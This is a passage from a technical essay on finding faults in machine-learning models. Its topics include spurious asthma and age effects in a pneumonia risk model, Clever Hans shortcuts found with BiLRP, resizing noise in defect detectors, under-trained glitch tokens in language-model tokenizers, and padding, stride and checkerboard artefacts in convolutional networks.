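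The pattern was real and also held for the test patients. Caruana (2022) points out that such a model works for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, but must be corrected before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The 1990s project's neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression on one dataset, but the researchers rejected them for use on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a network, but they couldn't see what else it had learned. The later curves support that caution, because they show that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients got care sooner or more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-learning program had no rules about chest pain or heart disease,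 and suggests that the old neural network had probably learned both patterns unnoticed.

An expert can repair the additive model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either edit leaves the other curves unchanged. If the developer instead drops the asthma column and retrains the model, the remaining curves can change, and a related column such as wheezing may take over part of the effect.

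### Missing values and cut-offs

Other oddities in the curves came from how staff had filled in the records, or from how people behave at certain ages.

| Curve | Shape | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | No change in risk between 40 and 120 | No recorded values in that range: 91% of patients had a rate of 0, meaning "normal" or "not measured" |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test | Low risk at 0 | Doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy |
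| Age | Small jump at 67 | Retirement, with changes in activity and insurance |
| Age | Second jump at 86 | Different treatment of patients over 85, or chance |
| Age | Drop above 100 | Too few patients |

The first two rows would matter as soon as the hospital changed its recording or testing habits. If nurses began to enter everyone's pulse, most patients would have values between 40 and 120, where the model had no training data. If doctors ordered the kidney test for everyone, healthy patients would lose the low score that came with a 0. Some software fills gaps with the column's average instead. The unmeasured patients then all have the same ordinary-looking value, and the curve may have a narrow dip or spike there.

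Caruana later advised being wary of jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human, social or policy effects. This is plausible, since pensions and treatment guidelines can change abruptly at a given age and bodies usually don't. The causes the table gives for the two jumps in the age curve are still guesses. When Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients, the curves agreed fairly well around age 67 but less well from 86 on. They suggest fitting the model to other patients to see whether the second jump persists.

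Smoother methods can hide such clues. When the researchers fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth by design, they lost detail and accuracy. Medical experts in the 1990s had divided age into ranges such as 64–68 and 69–72. Using such ranges for the continuous features also made the additive model slightly less accurate.

In a second dataset, from a large hospital, the model predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. It gave babies under about two months an unusually low risk because the hospital counted birth as a stay and most babies go home healthy. If a newborn later came back to be admitted for a first illness, that counted as a readmission. The model had almost 4,000 features, too many for anyone to read every curve, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the curves by how much each added to one patient's risk.

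### Explaining why two images look alike

A single pixel has no fixed meaning, so a developer would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel. Many image models also don't output labels that could be explained. They learn from unlabelled or captioned pictures to turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and developers then train small classifiers on those numbers. A fault in the representation can affect every classifier built on it.

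Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults by asking why a model represents two images as similar. The similarity of images $x$ and $x'$ is the dot product $y=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$, where $\Phi_k$ is the $k$-th number in the representation. Their method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to divide each of these numbers among the pixels of its image, then multiplies the shares:

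$$R_{ii'}=\sum_k R_i\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\,R_{i'}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

The result is the amount that pixel $i$ of one image and pixel $i'$ of the other together add to the similarity. If the shares for each $\Phi_k$ add up to $\Phi_k$, the scores for all pairs add up to $y$. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the first depending on printed text and the second on the lungs. If two X-rays both have the values 3 and 1, their similarity is $3\times3+1\times1=10$, and BiLRP assigns 9 of it to the text. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so the software sums the scores over patches and draws lines between the patches that contribute most to the similarity.

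The researchers applied this to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. As in many early COVID-19 studies, they combined 2,597 negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a public collection, 342 of them positive. A simple classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representation had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. In the test set, it labelled every negative NIH X-ray correctly but gave false positives for 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) from the public collection.

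BiLRP connected pairs of positive X-rays through the written annotations on them. Heat maps of the classifier also marked annotations, including some in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID-19. The annotations on the public collection's negative X-rays differed from those on the NIH X-rays, which would explain why the classifier often misclassified the public negatives. Kauffmann and colleagues inferred this from the maps and didn't test it by erasing the annotations, but the swapped side markers in DeGrave and colleagues' audit make it plausible. BiLRP revealed the annotations without using the source of each X-ray, which a developer would need to know to calculate error rates by source.

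### Cropping, logos and a repair

How developers prepare training images can also determine what a model learns to ignore. SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled photographs, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping random regions, changing the colours and blurring. It then trains a network to give the two copies similar representations, and copies of different photographs dissimilar ones. In a photograph of an angler holding a fish, both crops are likely to include the person in the middle, which is enough to match them. Training therefore does little to make the network represent the fish.

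BiLRP suggested that the similarity between two photographs of coho salmon under SimCLR came from the people holding the fish. The same was true of Barlow Twins, which also uses random crops. CLIP relied on people's faces and, for garbage trucks, on a text logo in the lower left corner. Faces and printed words help CLIP match images with captions. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers on each representation to distinguish 16 kinds of fish and 8 kinds of truck.

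| Representation | Fish: all photographs | Fish: only photographs with people | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo added to every photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Network trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 83.2% |

For the photographs with people, the researchers reweighted the species so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the species. The drop for SimCLR is weak evidence by itself, because its accuracy on photographs without people was just as low, at 78.4%. The errors are stronger evidence, because with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, over 70% of them were wrong guesses of one of the six species that people most often pose with, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels. Cropping is the likely cause, but this is unproven because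 nobody retrained SimCLR without it.

The logo test gives clearer evidence because it changes only one thing. More than half of CLIP's errors on the edited photographs were guesses of "garbage truck", compared with under 15% for the other models. To repair CLIP, the researchers removed from an early layer the feature maps that responded most to text.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy with logos |
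|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps undid almost all the damage without worsening results on the original photographs, but removing 20 also took away something the classifier needed. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the representation itself, because otherwise every team that builds on it has to fix the same fault again. However, they tested the repaired CLIP only on trucks, and the repair would presumably harm an application that has to read shop signs. They report no such repair for PubMedCLIP.

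### A better resizing algorithm that caused more misses

Changing how software resizes images can break a model even when the new method is better. Kauffmann and colleagues showed this with a detector of manufacturing defects that learns only from pictures of sound products. It scores a new picture $x$ by its distance to the most similar training pictures $u_j$:

$$o(x)=\operatorname{softmin}_j \|x-u_j\|^2$$

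The softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. The method labels a product "defective" if its score is above a threshold. It did well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, five of the 15 products in a standard dataset. Heat maps mostly marked the real defects, but they also marked a lot of irrelevant background.

To find out what the detector was responding to there, the researchers divided its score by frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Any picture is a sum of fixed wave patterns $v_k$ of different frequencies, and the squared distance splits exactly into one part for each pattern:

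$$\|x-u\|^2=\sum_k \big(v_k\cdot(x-u)\big)^2$$

The defects were mostly in the middle frequencies. Much of the irrelevant score came from high-frequency detail, such as wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles.

The software had shrunk the pictures by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest, which leaves jagged, noisy detail. When the researchers instead shrank the test pictures with antialiasing, which smooths such detail away, the share of defective products the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

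Cleaner test pictures can make a detector miss more defects, as a simplified example shows. Suppose noise in the test picture and noise in the training picture each add 3 to the squared distance, and a defect adds 5. A sound product then scores 6 and a defective one 11, so a threshold of 9 separates them. If the test picture has no noise, the defective product scores only 8, and the detector misses it.

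The noise came from the software that prepared the pictures, as did the bands of padding that a network took as evidence of aeroplanes. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a pretrained network, was also affected. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes, possibly because the thin bent bristles that mark a defect became too faint.

The fix was to blur every picture before it reached the detector, both in training and in use. With the new resizing method, blurring raised the simple detector's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96. Blurring works here because the defects are visible at lower frequencies, so it would be a poor choice for a product whose defects are hairline scratches.

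### Swapped colour channels

A heat map usually can't show that a network has learned the wrong colours. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a program that mistakenly changes the order of the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green before each image reaches the network. If the program does this in both training and testing, the network can learn the wrong colours, and its accuracy may not reveal the fault. The fault would cause problems when someone used the network in another program that passes the colours correctly.

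Activation maximisation can expose the swap. Instead of explaining the output for a given picture, it searches for a picture that a chosen unit responds to strongly:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big(a(x)-R(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, and $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural pictures. The search starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the result. Without the penalty, the search tends to produce noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. A newer version searches among pictures that a separate network can generate.

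Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs with deliberately swapped colours, then used a second network to generate pictures for the classifier's output units. The pictures had the swapped colours too. A generating network can add its own patterns to the pictures, which makes some visualisations misleading, but this one had learned to imitate ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the swapped colours must have come from the classifier. A developer who didn't know about the swap might dismiss the strange colours as a flaw of the method. The developer can check by saving the array of numbers that enters the classifier's first layer and displaying it as a picture.

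### Tokens that training barely reached

Language models have a similar weak point in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Developers usually build the vocabulary of tokens before they train the model, using a smaller collection of text. If a string is common in that collection but rare in the training data, it gets a token that the model is rarely trained on.

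The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" caused some models to behave strangely. Researchers listed 141 such "glitch tokens" in 2023, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of them never occur in a web collection of 9 billion tokens.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced some tokens to their source. The programming model StarCoder2 has a long token of run-together Latin filler text that came from a single document about long variable names in Java. Merging short tokens into longer ones also leaves fragments behind. GPT-2 has a token for the start of a user name, " TheNitrome", that is rarely used because a longer token covers the full name, " TheNitromeFan".

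Developers can find such tokens by inspecting the model's token embeddings. Training doesn't adjust a token's input embedding when the token is absent from the input, except that weight decay may shrink it towards zero. A very small embedding therefore suggests that the token rarely or never appeared in training. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the same relationship to estimate how often each of the 256 single-byte tokens appeared in a model's training.

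Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, which calls for a different test. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that aren't the right answer, so tokens that are never right all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings $E_i$ of tokens known to be unused, call the average $u$, and measure how far every other token is from that direction:

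$$C_i=1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

They then take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. For OLMo, they also tested almost the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens. The top 2% included 175 of these, so testing only that group would have missed 16.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
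|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX's developers built the vocabulary from the model's own training data, while Qwen's developers extended a large vocabulary from OpenAI. For Qwen, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so there are probably more failing tokens beyond the 2% cut-off.

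The newest counts are far higher because they use a broader definition. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any task. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens (17.17% of its vocabulary) and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 (11.86%). These figures show that vocabulary problems persist, but not that under-training has become more common, because a model can miscount the letters of a word it has seen millions of times. For example, one model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts, but answered correctly when the name had a space in it.

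Under-trained tokens can also point to faults in the code that prepares text. Land and Bartolo noticed strange tokens for the English flag in Cohere's Command R models and traced them to a conversion step in a public tool for reading Wikipedia pages. Over 1,400 emoji tokens in the same models were unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produced them from any text. The model Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently", probably because a program mishandled the line-break code "\n".

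*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) looks for patterns across the output matrix, which holds the output embeddings of all tokens. A standard decomposition of this matrix gives its main directions, and the tokens that score highest on each direction form a group. A score based on these directions picked out a glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B without running the model, but this is a modest test because it involves only one token, which people had already reported. In Gemma-2-2B, the most tightly clustered group consisted of English words with the old long "s". Miyashita concludes that the training data contained many old books. But the cluster could equally mean that the model rarely saw these words, because Land and Bartolo found many under-trained tokens with the long "s" in the first Gemma models, and under-trained tokens share a direction anyway.

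The best time to fix a vocabulary is before the main training run. Land and Bartolo advise developers to check that every token is unchanged after being converted to text and back, and to look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. In *MUTANT* (2025), a tokenizer that used the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word phrases left far fewer under-trained tokens than ordinary BPE did.

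For a finished model, developers can change the tokenizer's output instead. Tang and colleagues keep the tokenizer's merge rules but replace each glitch token in the input with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text, which they choose by testing several on the model. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and broke none of the normal ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the merge rule behind each glitch token fixed only 41% of the glitch tokens and broke 6% of the normal ones. Without the faulty token "rastructure", for instance, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure".

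## Design faults in convolutional networks

A network can also fail on faultless inputs because of its design. The designer of a convolutional network chooses how wide the filters are, how far they move at each step and what they read beyond the edge of the image, often copying these settings from an earlier network. Training adjusts the weights but not these settings. Three studies, from 2013, 2016 and 2020, each traced an odd pattern to one or two of these settings and changed them.

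### Filters, strides and padding

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and moves the filter along. The stride is the number of pixels it moves each time. The centre of a 3×3 filter can't reach the outermost pixels, so each convolution would shrink the map by two rows and two columns. Most networks avoid this with zero padding, a border of zeros that the software adds around the map before the convolution. For a row of $n$ pixels, a filter of width $k$, a stride of $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, the number of outputs is

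$$\left\lfloor\frac{n+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Take a plain grey image in which every pixel is 1, and a 3×3 filter in which every weight is 1. Each output is then the number of real pixels under the filter. With one pixel of zero padding, the outputs for a 5×5 image at stride 1, a 5×5 image at stride 2 and a 4×4 image at stride 2 are

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&6&6&6&4\\6&9&9&9&6\\6&9&9&9&6\\6&9&9&9&6\\4&6&6&6&4\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}4&6&4\\6&9&6\\4&6&4\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}4&6\\6&9\end{bmatrix}$$

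Every pixel in the image has the same value, but the output drops at the borders. For the 4×4 image, it drops only at the top and left. Padding makes that image six pixels wide, and the filter covers columns 1–3 and then 3–5, so it never reaches the zeros in column 6.

Transposed convolution turns a small map into a larger one. The network multiplies the whole filter by each input number and adds the result to the output, moving along by the stride each time. With a filter of width 3, a stride of 2 and weights of 1, a row of four ones becomes 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, because neighbouring copies of the filter overlap by one pixel.

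### Aliasing in the 2012 ImageNet winner

Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what its layers had learned. The filters of the first layer are easy to view as small colour pictures, because their weights apply directly to pixels. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus projected activations back to the image:

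1. Run a photograph through the network, pick one activation, and set all the others in that layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block, so the method records where that number was (the "switch") and puts the signal back there.
3. Set negative values to zero.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which amounts to a transposed convolution.
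5. Repeat for each layer down to the pixels.

They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they displayed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) points out that the procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient. The difference is in step 3, where a gradient computation blocks the backward signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass, while this method blocks it wherever it is negative.

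AlexNet's first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The pictures for the second layer contained aliasing, which happens when a network samples a fine pattern at points too far apart. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and the filter moves 4 pixels at a time (a stride of 4), it samples the stripes at positions 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their cycle. The samples therefore repeat only every 20 pixels, and the next layer receives stripes four times as wide as the real ones. At stride 2, the positions are 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0, which preserves the correct count of two stripes in ten pixels. In general, stripes come through correctly only if they repeat less often than once every two strides.

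Zeiler and Fergus therefore replaced the first layer's 11×11 filters at stride 4 with 7×7 filters at stride 2. The aliasing disappeared from the pictures, and fewer filters were "dead". Top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right class isn't among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

The visualisation deserves some of the credit for the improvement over AlexNet, but the results don't show how much, because several other things changed as well and Zeiler and Fergus report no run in which only the first layer differs. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) notes that the new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer, where AlexNet had a stride of 1. Zeiler and Fergus restored some connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet's designers had left out to split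 the network across two graphics processors. They also noticed from pictures of the filters that a few were growing much stronger than the rest during training, and capped their strength.

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, suggest another source of the gain. They trained a close variant of AlexNet on images of different sizes, and in one set of experiments adjusted the first layer's filter and stride to keep the map after the first pooling step the same size. They concluded that larger images help mostly because they make the deeper maps larger, and much less because they contain finer detail. In the 2013 redesign, the second layer received a 55×55 map instead of a 27×27 one, so part of the improvement may have come from the larger map rather than from reduced aliasing.

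The second-layer pictures are also weaker evidence than they look. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that with max-pooling, the projection approximately recovers the input image even if the network's weights are random. In a trained network, the projection barely changed from one class to another, and it added texture-like patterns of its own. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) notes that the switches tie each picture to one photograph, so the picture doesn't directly show what the network has learned. Some of the "aliasing" may even come from the projection, because a filter of width 11 at stride 4 covers some pixels three times and others twice when projecting back to the image. The smaller filter at stride 2 covers them a little more evenly. The gap in the middle frequencies is safer evidence because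 it was visible in the filters themselves.

Later designers kept the change. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) compared three networks, of which only the one built for speed used a stride of 4 in the first layer. ResNet-18 also starts with 7×7 filters at stride 2. *Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) proposes learning the strides during training.

### A traffic light in a blind spot

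*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault discovered through a detector's failure on images from a moving car. The publicly available detector found a small but clearly visible traffic light in one frame and missed it completely in the next, although the picture had shifted only slightly up or down.

The detector uses 512 feature maps from its eleventh convolutional layer to find small objects. The researchers averaged these maps over the whole test set and saw straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes. To remove the scenes, they fed the network an input of zeros. The first layer's output was constant, since a border of zeros around an image of zeros makes no difference. But each unit's bias term made that constant nonzero, so the next layer received a map that differed from the border of zeros around it, much like the grey image with its 4s, 6s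 and 9s. The deviations at the border grew thicker from layer to layer, and from the eighth layer on they spread inwards as lines.

On the blank input, the detector gave "background" a higher score and "traffic light" a lower one in a band near the top. The researchers then checked whether this affected real detections. In a road scene with a plainly visible light inside the band, the detector gave the light a score of only 7%, far below the cut-off. When the researchers moved the whole picture up or down so that the light left the band, the score was high. They also made images with a single traffic light in a different place each time, and the detector failed exactly where the band was. These tests were needed to show that the lines are a fault of the model, because a line in an average map might have had no effect on the output.

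### Why 225 pixels work better than 224

The lines differed from one border to another because many filters had become lopsided. Alsallakh and colleagues traced this to padding that the filters use on one side only, as with the 4×4 image. For a layer with filter width $k$, stride $s$ and padding $p$, an input of height $h_{i-1}$ and an output of height $h_i$ fit together without leftovers if

$$h_{i-1}=s\,(h_i-1)+k-2p$$

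ResNet and MobileNet, a smaller network for phones, each have five layers that halve the feature map. In all of these layers, $s=2$ and $k-2p=1$, so the condition becomes $h_{i-1}=2h_i-1$. The usual input size for ImageNet images is 224×224.

| Halving layer | 224-pixel image: in → out | Input that would fit | 225-pixel image: in → out | Input that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 → 112 | 223 | 225 → 113 | 225 |
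| 2 | 112 → 56 | 111 | 113 → 57 | 113 |
| 3 | 56 → 28 | 55 | 57 → 29 | 57 |
| 4 | 28 → 14 | 27 | 29 → 15 | 29 |
| 5 | 14 → 7 | 13 | 15 → 8 | 15 |

With 224-pixel inputs, every halving layer leaves one row over, so its filters cover the zero padding at the top and left but not at the bottom and right. Sizes of the form $32a+1$, such as 193, 225 and 257, avoid this. The rule depends on the network's design. VGG halves its maps with unpadded 2×2 pooling, so an input size of 224 fits, unlike 225.

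The researchers retrained five networks on 225×225 images. The extra row and column contained a constant, so they added no information about the picture.

| ImageNet accuracy | 224×224 | 225×225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

The gains were small but all in the same direction, and the average filters became much more symmetric. Some of the gain may come from the final map growing from 7×7 to 8×8. The evidence linking uneven padding to lopsided filters is stronger, because the filters were also symmetric in networks trained at 224 pixels with other kinds of padding.

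### Other kinds of padding

Instead of zeros, the software can fill the border with values from the map itself. For a row 1, 2, 3, the options look like this:

| Padding | Padded row |
|---|---|
| Zero | **0**, 1, 2, 3, **0** |
| Symmetric (mirror, edge included) | **1**, 1, 2, 3, **3** |
| Reflect (mirror, edge left out) | **2**, 1, 2, 3, **2** |
| Circular | **3**, 1, 2, 3, **1** |

With symmetric padding, the output for the plain grey image is 9 everywhere. Alsallakh and colleagues switched the traffic-light detector to symmetric padding without retraining it, and it found lights in its former blind spots. They then retrained the detector in the same way as the original. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover, is at least a set threshold.

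| Required overlap | Average precision, zero padding | Average precision, symmetric padding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 50% | 49.58% | 57% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 90% | 0.007% | 0.02% |

The biggest gains are at 50% and 75%, so the lines had also harmed the placement of the boxes. Lights near the right and bottom borders remained hard to detect because the image size still didn't fit. Zero padding can be a better choice than symmetric padding, because it can make training and use up to 50% faster and it marks the border for the network, which some tasks need.

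### Neurons that detect the border

Convolution makes it harder for a network to use location, but padding restores some information about location. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains that exact zeros almost never occur inside a noisy image, so a patch with a strip of them must lie at the edge.

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched three trained networks for filters that had specialised in detecting padding. For each filter, they compared the activations along each border with those in the rest of the map, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. An ordinary edge detector would also stand out on this test, because padding looks like an edge. They therefore compared the border activations again, this time with an equal number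 of the highest or lowest activations from the middle. A filter that still stood out was responding more distinctly to padding than to edges in the picture.

ResNet-50 had 81 such filters, MobileNetV3 had 138 and GoogLeNet had 58, or about 2% of the filters examined. A slightly looser threshold raised ResNet-50's count to 193.

To see whether these filters mattered, the researchers switched only the 81 in ResNet-50 to reflect padding, then added up the probability the network gave each class over the 50,000 validation images. The total for "cheetah" rose by 10% and the total for "drum" fell by 9%. Of the 99 classes that gained more than 5%, 94 were specific kinds of animal, compared with one of the 111 that lost more than 5%. Switching 81 random filters from the same layers left most classes almost unchanged. So the network had been using the border as weak evidence against animals, possibly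 because photographers frame animals with more space around them, though nobody has tested that explanation.

The effect on final answers was slight. Only 67 of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most got a different label. Whether border detection is a fault depends on the task. It gives the network a useful reference point in retina scans, which are always framed the same way, but is more likely to be a shortcut in holiday photographs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately trigger these filters by adding a line of zeros to the picture, and suggest training with such lines as a safeguard.

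*Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) calls zero padding the most common choice, but uses circular padding for the left and right edges of its physical simulation, where one side continues into the other. The zero-padding fault recurred in *AdaSpot* (Xarles, Escalera and colleagues, 2026), a model that finds the exact video frame of an event, such as a tennis ball's bounce. The model scans each frame at low resolution, then rescans the region with the strongest activations at high resolution. Zero padding weakens activations near the border, which pulls this region towards the centre. Padding with values from the activation map instead of zeros raised the score from 72.15 to 73.30 on tennis and from 51.01 to 53.02 on football, averaged over three training runs.

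Networks can partly make up for bad padding. In *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025), networks that sharpen low-resolution images learned to reduce their errors near the border to about the same level whatever the padding. Networks with zero padding had a slightly higher error over the whole image, which fits the idea that the correction takes up capacity the network could use for something else.

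### Checkerboards in generated images

Around 2016, many generated images had a fine checkerboard pattern on close inspection, especially in areas of strong colour. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, blamed the transposed convolutions with which generators build a large image from a small map. If the filter width isn't a multiple of the stride, neighbouring copies of the filter overlap unevenly. At width 3 and stride 2, the counts alternate between 1 and 2 along a row. In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply:

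$$\begin{bmatrix}1&2&1&2\\2&4&2&4\\1&2&1&2\\2&4&2&4\end{bmatrix}$$

Some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. This affects strong colours most, because the bias term can supply the average colour by itself and only differences from that average have to pass through the uneven filter.

Training could in principle find weights that cancel the pattern, but this rules out many otherwise useful filters, and in practice networks don't cancel it completely. Filters of width 4 at stride 2 overlap evenly, yet networks that used them still produced milder checkerboards.

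The remedy is to enlarge the map and convolve it in separate steps. The network first repeats each value, so that $a, b$ becomes $a, a, b, b$. It then applies an ordinary convolution at stride 1, which covers every pixel away from the border equally often. Odena and colleagues tried this in a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones.

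| Layers with transposed convolution | Checkerboard |
|---|---|
| Last two | Repeats every 2 and every 4 pixels |
| Last only | Repeats every 2 pixels |
| None | None |

The patterns already appeared in generators with random weights, so neither the training data nor adversarial training was their original cause. A designer can therefore look for the fault before training the model.

Both designs are still in use. Tida, Hossen and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Kernel-Segregated Transpose Convolution Operation*, describe transposed convolution at stride 2 as the most common component in GAN generators. *Bubble2Heat* (2025), which infers temperatures from pictures of boiling liquid, resizes first specifically to avoid checkerboards. However, *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports a finding by Durall and colleagues that both methods distort an image's frequencies enough for a classifier to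 recognise generated pictures from their spectrum.

### Checkerboards in heat maps

The same arithmetic affects explanations. Software computes the gradient of a convolution for each input pixel by running a transposed convolution, so a network that doesn't generate images can still have a checkerboard in its gradient heat maps. Max-pooling adds another fine pattern, because the gradient passes back only to the largest number in each block.

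Such a pattern may be a fault of the model or an artefact of the explanation. Two tiny models show the difference. One sums the outputs of a width-3, stride-2 filter whose weights are all 1. The other returns the larger of two pixels, whose values are 0.50 and 0.51. The developer raises one pixel by 0.1 in each model.

| Model | Pixel raised by 0.1 | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change |
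|---|---|---|---|
| Strided filter | Under two copies of the filter | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strided filter | Its neighbour, under one copy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Max-pooling | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Max-pooling | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 |

Both heat maps would show strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels. In the max-pooling model, the output depends almost equally on both pixels, so the developer can learn almost nothing from the contrast. In the strided model, the output really does depend twice as much on one pixel as on the next, for no good reason. Odena and colleagues suspected that this unevenness might make networks easier to fool with tiny changes to the image, but did not test it. They did find that it can do harm during training. A discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer passed uneven gradients to the generator, which then produced strong checkerboards. When that layer had a stride of 1,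 the checkerboards were very mild.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied the fine patterns in ResNet-50's gradients. An untrained copy of the network had them too, so they didn't come from training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced them. The researchers then filtered the fine detail out of the gradients and used what was left to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were nearly as good as with the full gradient, and clearly better than with zeros, noise or a shuffled gradient, so most of the fine detail was an artefact.

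A developer who finds a regular pattern in a heat map can combine these checks:

- Compute the same map for an untrained copy of the network. If the pattern is still there, the design or the explanation method produces it, and the training data are not to blame.
- Shift the image by a pixel or two. A pattern that reflects the picture's content moves along with it, while one that comes from strides or padding stays with the grid.
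- Change the marked pixels and, separately, their unmarked neighbours by a realistic amount, and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ as the map predicts, the model has a fault.

The traffic-light detector fails the last check because its score collapsed when the light entered the band. If a checkerboard turns out to be an artefact, the heat map needs repairing. Muzellec and colleagues remove frequencies above a cut-off that they choose separately for each network and attribution method. This raised the faithfulness score of plain gradients on ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.28, but they had chosen the cut-off to maximise that score on other images, and a second measure of quality hardly changed. The filter made less difference for vision transformers, whose fine patterns probably have another cause.

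## Design faults in transformers

In attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens exchange information, the weights must add up to one, even when no token holds anything useful. Convolutional networks don't have this design constraint. Trained transformers often put much of the attention weight on a few tokens with little content. These tokens clutter heat maps and sometimes harm results, though researchers disagree about whether they are a fault.

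### A head with nothing to attend to

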